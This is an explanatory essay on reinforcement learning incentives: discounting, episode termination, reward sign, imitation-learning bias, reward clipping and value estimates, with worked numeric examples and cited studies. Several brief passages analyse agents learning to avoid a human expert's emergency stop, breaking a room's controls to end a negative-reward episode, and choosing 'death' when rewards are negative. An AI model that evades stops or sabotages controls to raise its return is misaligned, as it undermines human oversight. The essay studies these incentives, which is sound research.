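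The collector already gets the highest possible return, 100, but it keeps that return only by collecting at every step. If it stops for good, its remaining value drops to 0. It is therefore not satiated, because a satiated agent can stop without losing anything.

A different reward can make a discounted agent satiable under the same ceiling. Suppose the agent gets 1 at every step on which it holds at least ten coins. Once it has ten that it can't lose, its remaining value is 100 and an eleventh adds nothing. A setpoint also has to come from the reward, as in the two temperature objectives. Discounting only makes the total penalty for a lasting deviation from the target temperature finite and, where the reward rises as the deviation shrinks, favours quick corrections.

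### Near rewards and far ones

Discounting changes how the agent weighs a reward's size against its delay. Suppose the agent can have 1 unit after 1 step or 3 units after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 0.99 for the earlier reward and 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.10, for the later one, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.98, they are 0.98 and about 0.40, so it takes the single unit. The preference switches at about γ = 0.989.

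Neither the agent's existing wealth nor the scale of the rewards affects this choice. Adding 50 steps to both delays wouldn't change it either, because that multiplies both discounted rewards by the same number. An agent that plans today to wait for the larger reward will therefore still want to wait when the time comes.

The same trade-off determines whether the agent gives up reward now to earn more later. Suppose the collector can spend 20 steps repairing a coin press, earning nothing meanwhile, and then get two coins per step forever instead of one. At γ = 0.99, the repair is worth 0.99²⁰ × 200, or about 164, against 100 without it. At γ = 0.95, it is worth about 14 against 20, so the agent doesn't repair the press. The repair becomes worthwhile when γ is above about 0.966. At γ = 0.99, the agent will give up at most 68 steps of earnings to double its income, because the first 69 steps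 account for just over half of its discounted return without the project.

Discounting restrains an agent that maximizes the discounted return exactly. Such an agent has almost no reason to build defences against a threat ten thousand steps away, since at γ = 0.99 a reward at that distance has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But discounting only limits slow projects, so an agent with a short horizon can be as acquisitive as one with a long horizon. If the agent could repair the press in one step, it would do so at any γ above 0.5, and it would go on to a second and third press as long as each one brought its reward soon enough.

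### Average reward

Designers can also keep the objective finite without discounting or ending the task if they rank policies by average reward per step. They add up the rewards over T steps, divide by T, and let T grow without limit. If no single reward exceeds R, the average can't exceed R either. The total number of coins still goes to infinity, but the average is 1 for an agent that collects a coin at every step and 0.5 for one that collects a coin half the time.

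One argument for the average-reward criterion is that γ usually doesn't correspond to anything in the task. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls it a typically unphysical setting that researchers have to tune for performance. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) observes that even when researchers train with a discount, they evaluate the finished policy without one in the vast majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

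*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes a stronger objection about tasks that never end. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, and among those it can represent, one may have a higher discounted value than another from some states and a lower value from others. Designers then can't identify a single best policy without deciding which states matter. Average reward provides one ranking. Standard discounted methods also find different policies at different values of γ. In the coin press example, a collector at γ = 0.95 averages 1 when it could average 2.

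*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites a proof that when γ is close enough to 1, every policy that is best with discounting also has the best average reward. For that reason, and because researchers understand discounted algorithms better, the study tested those algorithms but scored them by average reward. However, raising γ makes learning slower and less stable, which *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives as a reason to optimize average reward directly. There are still few average-reward algorithms for neural networks, but they have beaten discounted ones on some continuing control tasks.

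If anything, maximizing average reward puts less of a limit on how much an agent seeks than discounting does. A finite delay doesn't change the long-run average, so the collector should repair the press even if the job takes a million steps. Many average-reward methods subtract the current average from each reward. This average doesn't act as a setpoint, because the agent doesn't try to bring an above-average reward back down. It adopts whatever raised the reward, and the average rises too.

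### Discounting in language-model training

For language models the ceiling R/(1 − γ) is mostly irrelevant, because responses have finite length and scores are bounded, which already keeps the return finite. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same return whether the model used 50 tokens or 5,000.

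With γ below 1, each extra token reduces the discounted reward for the same correct answer. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer counts for about 0.78 of its full reward after 250 tokens and about 0.61 after 500. A few groups have used this effect on purpose. For example, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts by turn, where a turn is one message or tool call by the model.

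Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, also discounted by turns, in a guessing game. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess the model learned whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns, approaching the efficiency of binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. Liu and colleagues put the optimum at log₂(50), about 5.6 turns. (That is an approximation. Perfect halving takes 4.86 guesses on average and never more than six.)

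In the sample game at γ = 0.9, the model guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23 and then correctly concluded that the number was 22. At γ = 0.999 it repeated a guess and used all ten tries without finding the number. The discount gives a clear reason for the difference in speed. At γ = 0.9, a correct sixth guess counts for 0.59 and a correct tenth for 0.39, whereas at γ = 0.999 the two differ by less than half a percent. But the discount doesn't fully explain the failure. If a correct guess earns the reward, halving the range is still the best strategy at γ = 0.999, because it always succeeds within ten tries. The stronger discount seems to have helped the model find a strategy that was also best under the weaker one. This was one small model on a toy problem, and the sample games are only illustrations.

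In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) tested discounting on mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. Tokens in the final answer did not add to the discount, and the reward for proper formatting was not discounted. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers, which saved tokens.

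They proved that, when answers are simply right or wrong, a policy that remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a model can be right 90% of the time with 500 reasoning tokens or 88% of the time with 300. At γ = 0.9999, the longer method has a slightly higher expected discounted reward, 0.856 against 0.854. At γ = 0.999, the shorter method is well ahead, 0.65 against 0.55, even though it is wrong more often.

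The experiments used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six sets of problems. In all twelve comparisons the discounted model wrote shorter responses, by 13% to 43%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B went from 218 tokens to 170 while its accuracy stayed at 91%. Accuracy rose in nine comparisons, by as much as 10 points, and the largest loss was 1.2 points. These results are partly due to selection, because for each model Ayoub and colleagues picked the discounted version with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy in training was at least as high as without discounting. They also gave the discounted models extra practice responses where needed to make the total amount of training text comparable. A harmless discount therefore existed for these models, but finding it took a search. On another model, smaller values of γ shortened responses further and could reduce accuracy.

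Newer results from longer tasks are less favourable to discounting. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps through many tool calls. Their method rewards each turn for the progress it makes, and they compared γ = 0.95 per turn with no discount. Removing the discount raised the share of completed tasks from 68% to 72% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 68% to 78% at 9 billion and from 65% to 79% at 35 billion. The first gain is little more than the variation between training runs, but the other two are substantial. Removing the discount also improved a rival method at the two larger sizes.

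Ma and colleagues call the effect a "length tax". When several attempts at a task all succeed, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. With the discount, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models took 9% and 20% fewer turns than models trained with GRPO, a common method without a critic or a discount. Their performance suffered most on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. This fits the theory of Ayoub and colleagues if a discount of 0.95 per turn is too far from 1 for such tasks. At that rate, twenty extra turns cut the value of a success to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

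These discounts always favor the shorter of two responses that are equally likely to be right, so they set no fixed target length. At γ = 0.999, each token saved raises the discounted reward for a correct answer by about 0.1%, so shortening a response increases the expected reward until losing another token would reduce the chance of success by a larger proportion. For a given problem this can produce a best length, below which writing more would increase the expected reward. But the best length depends on the difficulty of the problem, and it falls whenever the model finds a quicker route to the answer. A reward for matching a stated length of 300 tokens would favor padding a correct answer of 170, whereas discounting would favor shortening it to 160 if it stayed correct.

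## How episodes end and what the end does to value

Discounting gives late rewards less weight, but the end of an episode can remove them. How much an agent loses when an episode ends depends on the training code, which can count everything after the last step as worth nothing or assume that the task continues. This choice, together with the sign of the rewards, can make an agent stall in front of a goal or hurry to end the episode.

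### Termination and truncation

Suppose the coin collector's critic has learned the correct value of 10 at γ = 0.9, and the agent picks up a coin on the last step of an episode. If the episode terminates there because a trapdoor opens, the critic's target for that step is the reward alone, which is 1. If a time limit truncates it, the critic's estimate for the next state can stand in for the coins the agent had no time to collect, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another bootstrapping. In general, with r for the reward and v(s′) for the estimate of the next state:

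- after a termination, target = r
- after any other step, including a truncation, target = r + γv(s′)

Code that treats the time limit as a terminal state gives the critic conflicting targets. Suppose each step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, episodes last ten steps, and the critic sees the same observation at every step. If v is the critic's estimate, nine of every ten targets are 1 + 0.9v and the tenth is 1. The estimate settles at their average, where v = 1 + 0.81v, or about 5.3. This is too low for a task that continues indefinitely, where the value is 10. It is also wrong for a task that really ends after ten steps, where the value falls from about 6.5 at the first step to 1 at the last.

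*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls a related error "truncation bias". It arises when an evaluator assumes that a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal, which makes the robot's policy look worse than it is. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the error by letting episodes run past their nominal limit, so the returns leave out less reward. At γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps bring the missing part below 1% of the upper bound on the return.

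### A clock for the agent, or a look past the limit

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) proposed different remedies for two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, as in a ten-minute game, the agent's observation should include the remaining time. If the limit is only there to restart the agent in varied situations, the critic should bootstrap at the limit as it does at any other step.

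"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents trained on the same small grid, with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, staying put carried none, and episodes ended after three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that was told how many steps remained went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

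In some tasks, an agent can't act optimally unless it knows how much time is left. In another example from the same paper, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell which step is the last does best by never jumping.

Pardo and colleagues then added a clock to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and tested it on 19 simulated control tasks. The clock improved performance on many of them, and without it PPO often became badly unstable at γ = 1. On a pendulum-balancing task, the critic with a clock learned a value that fell as the time limit approached, while the critic without one learned a constant. Behaviour changed most clearly on Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot is rewarded for moving forward. With a limit of 300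 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues called a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

With bootstrapping at the time limit, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In another task, the agent pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent that bootstrapped did far better than standard PPO. Bootstrapping also helped agents that learn from a store of past experience. How often an agent reaches the time limit changes as it improves, so old experience becomes misleading if the code records those cutoffs as terminations. In a gridworld where a larger store had seriously slowed learning, the size of the store hardly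 mattered once the agent bootstrapped at the limit.

These gains depend on the task. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) drew on more than 250,000 experiments in five simulated control tasks and found that handling time limits specially made no apparent difference. The paper suggests that the 1,000-step limit was too long to matter. The coin room supports this explanation. At γ = 0.99, treating the limit as a termination lowers the critic's estimate from 100 to about 91 when episodes last 1,000 steps, but to about 9 when they last ten. Pardo and colleagues did see improvements under 1,000-step limits, but the improvements came from giving the agent a clock, which changes what the agent can observe as well as what the critic learns.

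### What software does now

For years Gym, the most common interface between agents and training environments, reported the end of an episode with a single signal called "done". The signal didn't show whether the episode had terminated or been truncated, so users had to look elsewhere for the reason. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, handled time limits correctly. Gym version 0.26 and its successor Gymnasium therefore report termination and truncation separately. The developers deliberately broke compatibility with old code because it would otherwise have silently ignored the new information.

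Under the current rules, a time limit built into the task counts as a termination, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* says the agent's observation must then include the remaining time. Stable Baselines3, a popular collection of training algorithms, now handles time limits properly by default in methods that learn from stored experience, according to its *RL Algorithms* page. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true ends as standard practice for such methods. This practice isn't universal. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, compared his library with PufferLib, a fast training library, and found that PufferLib's code for this calculation still receives a single "done" signal.

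Training software can also split one episode into several pieces. Zehnder mentions T-PPO, a method for language models that works on windows of about 8,000 tokens within responses of up to 24,000. When a window ends before the response does, a critic has to estimate the value of the rest of the response.

The interface doesn't determine which events belong to the task. The Farama Foundation classes a robot's fall as a termination but a robot's leaving its permitted area as a truncation. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can press an emergency stop. When the code counted these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward added during fine-tuning was always zero, so termination alone was enough to cause it. The method therefore treats a stop as a truncation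 and keeps the next state in the critic's update.

### Running out of time and having enough

Suppose the coin collector has a clock, no discount, and a ten-step limit that is part of the task. Its remaining value is 10 at the start, 6 after four steps, and 0 after ten, whatever the agent holds. A second collector has 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1 for each coin until it has ten. Its remaining value also falls from 10 to 0, but because it has collected the coins, not because time has run out.

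| Situation | Remaining value with a ten-step clock | Remaining value when the agent wants ten coins |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with no coins | 10 | 10 |
| After four steps of collecting | 6 | 6 |
| After four steps of waiting | 6 | 10 |
| Start, with four coins as a gift | 10 | 6 |
| After ten steps of collecting | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with ten more steps granted | 10 | 0 |

In an ordinary run the two values match at every step, so a value estimate that declines to zero is not evidence that the agent has had enough. A gift, a delay or an extension makes the two values differ. The collector with the clock has as much reason to take the tenth coin as the first, just as the Hopper agent made its greatest effort when almost no value remained.

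### Why the sign of the reward matters

Unlike rescaling, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can influence when the episode ends. Suppose a goal pays 5 and ends the episode, every other step pays c, and the limit is 100 steps, with no discount. The agent starts beside the goal. Its return is 5 if it finishes at once, and 5 + 99c if it waits for 99 steps and reaches the goal on step 100.

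Waiting until the final step raises the return by 9.9 when c = +0.1, so the agent does best to stall, but lowers it by 9.9 when c = −0.1, so the agent should finish at once. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps and the agent went on receiving c after reaching the goal, both plans would return 5 + 99c, and the constant would not affect the choice between them.

The agent might never finish if the limit is only a truncation. With γ = 0.99 and bootstrapping at the limit, waiting forever for a reward of c per step is worth c/(1 − 0.99), or 100c. At c = 0.1 that is 10, twice the goal's reward of 5, so the best policy stays beside the goal indefinitely. At c = 0.04 it is 4, and the agent finishes at once. The dividing line is now c = 0.05 instead of zero, because delaying the goal's reward by one step reduces its value by 1%, or 0.05.

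Subtracting a constant from every reward can also remove the incentive to finish a task. The average-reward methods described earlier subtract the average reward, which does no harm when a task never ends. *Reward Centering* (2024) warns against this in episodic problems. In its example, the best policy originally reaches a goal as soon as possible, but after the subtraction every reward is zero, so wandering forever is as good as reaching the goal.

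The standard way of treating termination is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of zero at every later step, so it matters whether its other rewards are above or below zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this equivalence for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly, and called the end of its interaction with the environment "death". The agent avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative. Shifting all the rewards below zero is therefore enough to make an agent that avoided death choose it.

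The same effect can add a hidden penalty or bonus to an ordinary training task. *ReBound* (2026), which is about fast autonomous driving, points out that when a collision counts as a termination, the critic's target is only the immediate reward. A car that receives a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 would lose 99 units of future value in a crash, even if the designer set no penalty for crashing. If the designer instead gave the car a reward of −1 per step to make it hurry, a crash would let it avoid 99 units of future penalties.

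Zero is therefore a threshold for stopping. Without a discount, an agent that can end its episode at any time for no reward continues if it expects a positive total from continuing and stops if it expects a negative one. It does not try to keep its total near zero, as it would if zero were a setpoint. When c = +0.1, the agent beside the goal collects a return of 14.9, and it would collect more in a longer episode. The designer can move the threshold by changing the reward for ending the episode. If that reward is 3, the agent continues only when it expects more than 3 from continuing.

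This threshold can give an agent a reason to end the episode instead of holding a real setpoint. Suppose an agent's reward is minus the room's distance from 20°C, so it is never above zero. If the agent expects to be 3 degrees off for the next 100 steps whatever it does, continuing gives a total of -300 and ending the episode gives 0. It would do better to end the episode by breaking the controls than to keep regulating the room. Adding 5 to every reward changes the expected total to +200 and removes that incentive. The target is 20°C in both cases, so a designer who wants an agent to hold a setpoint also has to check whether ending the episode would give it a higher return.

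### Imitation learners that stall or quit

In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and the designer doesn't write the reward, so its sign is easier to overlook. In a method called GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, because everything after the end of the episode counts as zero.

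They illustrated the problem with a task that has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes back to the first position once before it finishes. With the positive reward, the discriminator gives about 0.30 for each move from the first position to the second, about 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for the move back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that the problem remains even with a perfect discriminator that rewards only the expert's own actions, since an agent can loop to repeat them.

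To test how much of an agent's success could come from this bias alone, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with an untrained one that always output 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolongs the episode. The bias hurt performance when the task was to finish quickly. When a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks, an agent with the positive reward completely failed to imitate the human demonstrators, even with 600 demonstrations.

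A reward that can be positive or negative doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents commonly learned to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy replaces the fixed zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and the discriminator scores that state as it does any other. Because the discriminator rewards behavior that looks like the expert's, the absorbing state earns a high reward if the expert tends to finish quickly and a low one if the expert tends to keep going. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021)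 notes, is that a task of finite length becomes endless and the environment needs extra code to supply the absorbing state.

Even when an algorithm learns the reward of the absorbing state, the end of an episode can still give away information about the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learned rewards, isolates this problem in two environments where the agent can choose to end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm only has to learn the sign of the reward to choose correctly. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of methods for learning rewards, episode endings also give away information in two standard benchmarks, one of which is the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The documentation adds that the remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues merely lets all algorithms exploit this information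 equally. By default, the library does not allow GAIL and similar methods to train when episodes can vary in length. The documentation recommends episodes of fixed length, in which an agent can't gain or lose reward by ending early.

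## Clipping and compressing rewards and value estimates

Reward clipping limits the size of each reward, while discounting and episode limits control how far into the future an agent's rewards count. Designers adopted clipping to keep training stable, and researchers only later worked out how it changes what an agent does.

### Why the Atari agents clipped rewards

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent called DQN on seven Atari 2600 games. DQN's network estimates the discounted return that would follow each action available in a state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward at each step was the change in the game's score. Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same network design and training settings for every game, but scores differ in scale from game to game. According to *Reward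 Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible return in Atari games ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

The scale matters because larger errors cause larger changes to the network. A learning rate that suits a game with errors of about 1 will produce changes at least a thousand times as large in a game with errors of about 1,000, which can destroy what the network has already learned. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They tested the agent on the real scores. They warned that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same rule in the 2015 version of DQN.

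### Pellets and ghosts

In Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points. After eating a special pellet, the player can briefly chase the four ghosts, which are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn. Ten pellets score 100 points and four ghosts score 3,000. With clipping, each pellet and each ghost gives a reward of 1, so the ten pellets give 10 and the four ghosts give 4. If an agent has time for only one of these, chasing the ghosts earns the higher score, but eating the pellets earns the higher reward. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agent also can't distinguish a pellet from a cherry, which is worth 100 points.

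van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explained that clipping makes an agent maximize how often rewards come instead of their sum. They trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games, once with clipped rewards and once with the real rewards and a method of their own, Pop-Art, to keep learning stable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards cared no more about ghosts than about pellets. The agent with real rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

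Real rewards didn't always lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, the agent with real rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brought many points at once and advanced the game to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blamed the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

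The agent trained on real rewards did at least as well as the one trained on clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games. Its median advantage was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where 100 is human performance, though its mean advantage was 34 points. With real rewards, scores rose sharply in games such as Centipede and Gopher and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. Clipping can therefore be a good rule of thumb for Atari and still train an agent to do something other than maximize the score.

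Clipping doesn't give the agent a reason to stop either, because the thousandth pellet adds 1 to the total reward, just as the first does.

### What replaced clipping

Pop-Art keeps the real rewards and rescales the network's targets. It tracks the targets' running average μ and spread σ, and trains the network to output (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the value estimates stay the same. For example, with μ = 50 and σ = 10, an output of 2 represents an estimate of 70. If μ then rises to 60 and σ to 100, the adjusted network outputs 0.1, which still represents 70.

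Pop-Art made the size of the network's updates much more uniform across games. With unclipped rewards and no Pop-Art, the typical size of the gradients, which determine those updates, varied by a factor of more than a million across 95% of the games. With clipping the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art it was less than 100. Because Pop-Art shifts and scales all estimates together, it doesn't change which policy is best. It also limits the size of the rescaled targets, to 100 at one setting that van Hasselt and colleagues give as an example. This doesn't limit the return, because σ grows when larger returns appear.

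Another approach compresses large value estimates. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, trained a network to predict h(z) instead of the return z, where

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

Compression turns a return of 100 into about 10 and a return of 3,000 into about 84. To calculate a target, the algorithm expands the estimate for the next state to its original scale, discounts it, adds the actual reward and compresses the result. Pohlen and colleagues proved that this method leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks without randomness.

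In a task with randomness, compression can change the best policy, just as taking square roots made the coin collector prefer one guaranteed coin to a 30% chance of four.

An agent using this method with one set of settings beat an average human player in 40 of 42 Atari games. The agent also learned from human demonstrations and used another stabilizing technique, so compression alone doesn't account for the result.

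DreamerV3, the agent with a learned model of its environment, uses a stronger compression called symlog, which turns a positive number x into ln(x + 1) and its negative, −x, into −ln(x + 1). Symlog turns 3,000 into about 8 and 89 million into about 18. The agent's networks learn to predict rewards and returns on this compressed scale, and the agent converts the predictions back when it needs actual amounts.

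Researchers still use clipping on Atari. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the real game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) criticizes the practice because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they come from very different situations in the game. Language model rewards often don't need clipping because many graders already give scores between 0 and 1.

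### Clipping, bending and capping

Clipping each reward, compressing each reward and capping the whole return all keep numbers small, but they affect the agent's choices differently. The table compares them on Ms. Pac-Man without discounting, along with the two ways of compressing the return.

| What the agent maximizes | Ten pellets | Four ghosts | Four ghosts and one pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points | 100 | 3,000 | 3,010 |
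| Sum of rewards, each clipped to 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of rewards, each bent by ln(r + 1) | 24.0 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| Return compressed by h | 10.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Return compressed by symlog | 4.615 | 8.007 | 8.010 |
| Return capped at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Compressing each reward separately keeps the four ghosts narrowly ahead of ten pellets. Eleven pellets would total 26.4 after compression and beat the ghosts, although the pellets are worth 110 points and the ghosts 3,000. Compressing the return avoids this reversal because it adds up the original rewards before shrinking the total. It also doesn't make an agent value further rewards less as its score rises. The estimate covers only rewards still to come, so after eating the ghosts the agent values the next pellet as it would have at the start.

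Only the cap on the return makes the extra pellet worthless. An agent that maximizes a capped return is satiable, like the agent whose score is min(coins, 10), and has no reason to give the pellet back.

To apply such a cap during an episode, the designer has to limit each reward to what remains under the cap. If the cap is 10 and the agent finds 1 coin, then 4, then 9, it should receive rewards of 1, 4 and 5, and nothing afterwards. The reward for the next coin depends on the running total, so the agent needs to observe or remember that total to choose well.

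Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, with one coin available at each step. Each coin gives a reward of 1 until the total from coins reaches 10, and every pickup subtracts 0.1 from the return. An agent that can observe its total stops after ten coins, for a return of 9. An agent that sees the same room at every step and has no memory gets 8 if it picks up every coin. It could skip some coins at random, but it can't reliably stop at the tenth.

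Standard Atari agents have little information about the rewards they have already received. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example from Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on something the agent can't observe. The paper's agent kept predicting a reward after receiving it, because its input didn't include past rewards. Such an agent would have trouble learning that it had received enough reward, even if its reward were capped.

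Clipping has the same effect as a cap on the return if an episode contains only one reward. Pohlen and colleagues imagine a version of bowling in which the player throws a single ball. With the reward clipped to 1, every policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal, so the reward doesn't favor knocking down all ten. Similarly, if a language model gets one score for a whole response, a ceiling on that score is also a ceiling on the return, and the model doesn't have to track a running total.

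### Estimates above the largest possible return

Clipping rewards doesn't stop the network from predicting more than the agent could ever receive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. They clipped rewards and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. But at least one estimate exceeded that limit in 61% of the runs with basic Q-learning, the learning rule behind DQN. Estimates frequently grew to more than a million, though they typically fell back below 100 later and never became infinite.

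*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this kind of growth to targets that an algorithm builds from its own estimates, which can create a self-reinforcing loop. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. A network with a single weight, w, estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, so the first state's target is γ × 2w. At γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98w, almost twice the current estimate.

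If the algorithm updates only the first state, w increases. This also raises the estimate for the second state, and therefore the next target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises w by 9.8%, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 11,000 after 100 updates, although the agent has never received a reward.

Q-learning adds an upward bias because it uses the highest estimate among the available actions. If four actions are all worth 5 and the estimates are 4, 5, 5 and 6, the algorithm uses 6. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. About 10% of double Q-learning runs produced impossible estimates. Using more real rewards before relying on an estimate also helped. Estimates went beyond 100 in 94% of basic Q-learning runs with one real reward in each target, and in 21% of runs with ten.

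Agents with impossible value estimates usually played worse, but a few played fairly well with estimates of around 1,000. In those runs, the network exaggerated every value but still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The agent chooses actions by comparing their estimates, so adding 900 to all of them wouldn't change its choices.

### Critics with a fixed range

A designer can build a limit on value estimates into the network. C51, the agent from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. Its value estimate is the probability-weighted average of these returns, so it can never exceed 10.

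To update the prediction, C51 multiplies each possible return by γ and adds the reward. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a return of 5.2 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 5.2 = 6.148. This falls between the available values 6.0 and 6.4, so the algorithm assigns 63% of that return's probability to 6.0 and 37% to 6.4. A return of 10 becomes 10.9, which the algorithm reduces to 10.

This range is much narrower than the range of possible returns, which could reach 100 with clipped rewards and γ = 0.99. The researchers chose it from preliminary experiments on five games, and C51 then beat DQN in 50 of 57 games. Other tasks may need a different range. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that designers often have to adjust the range when the size of the rewards changes.

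Suppose the coin collector has a critic of this kind with γ = 0.99. The true value is 100, but the critic can't output more than 10. If the agent collects a coin, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, which the algorithm reduces to 10. If it waits one step, the target is 9.9. The agent still prefers to collect, but the difference between the estimates is 0.1 instead of 1.

The limit also removes some differences completely. Half a coin would give a target of 10.4, which the algorithm also reduces to 10, so the critic rates half a coin and a whole coin equally. An agent with this critic might become careless about how much it collects. But that carelessness would come from an error in the critic's estimates, since whole coins would still give the agent a higher return.

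A critic for a language model can have the same range as the returns it estimates. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs and used the same model as the critic. When they prompted it with a problem and an unfinished proof, it output a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The final score for a proof was also between 0 and 1, and there was no discount, so the critic's estimate could never exceed the largest possible return.

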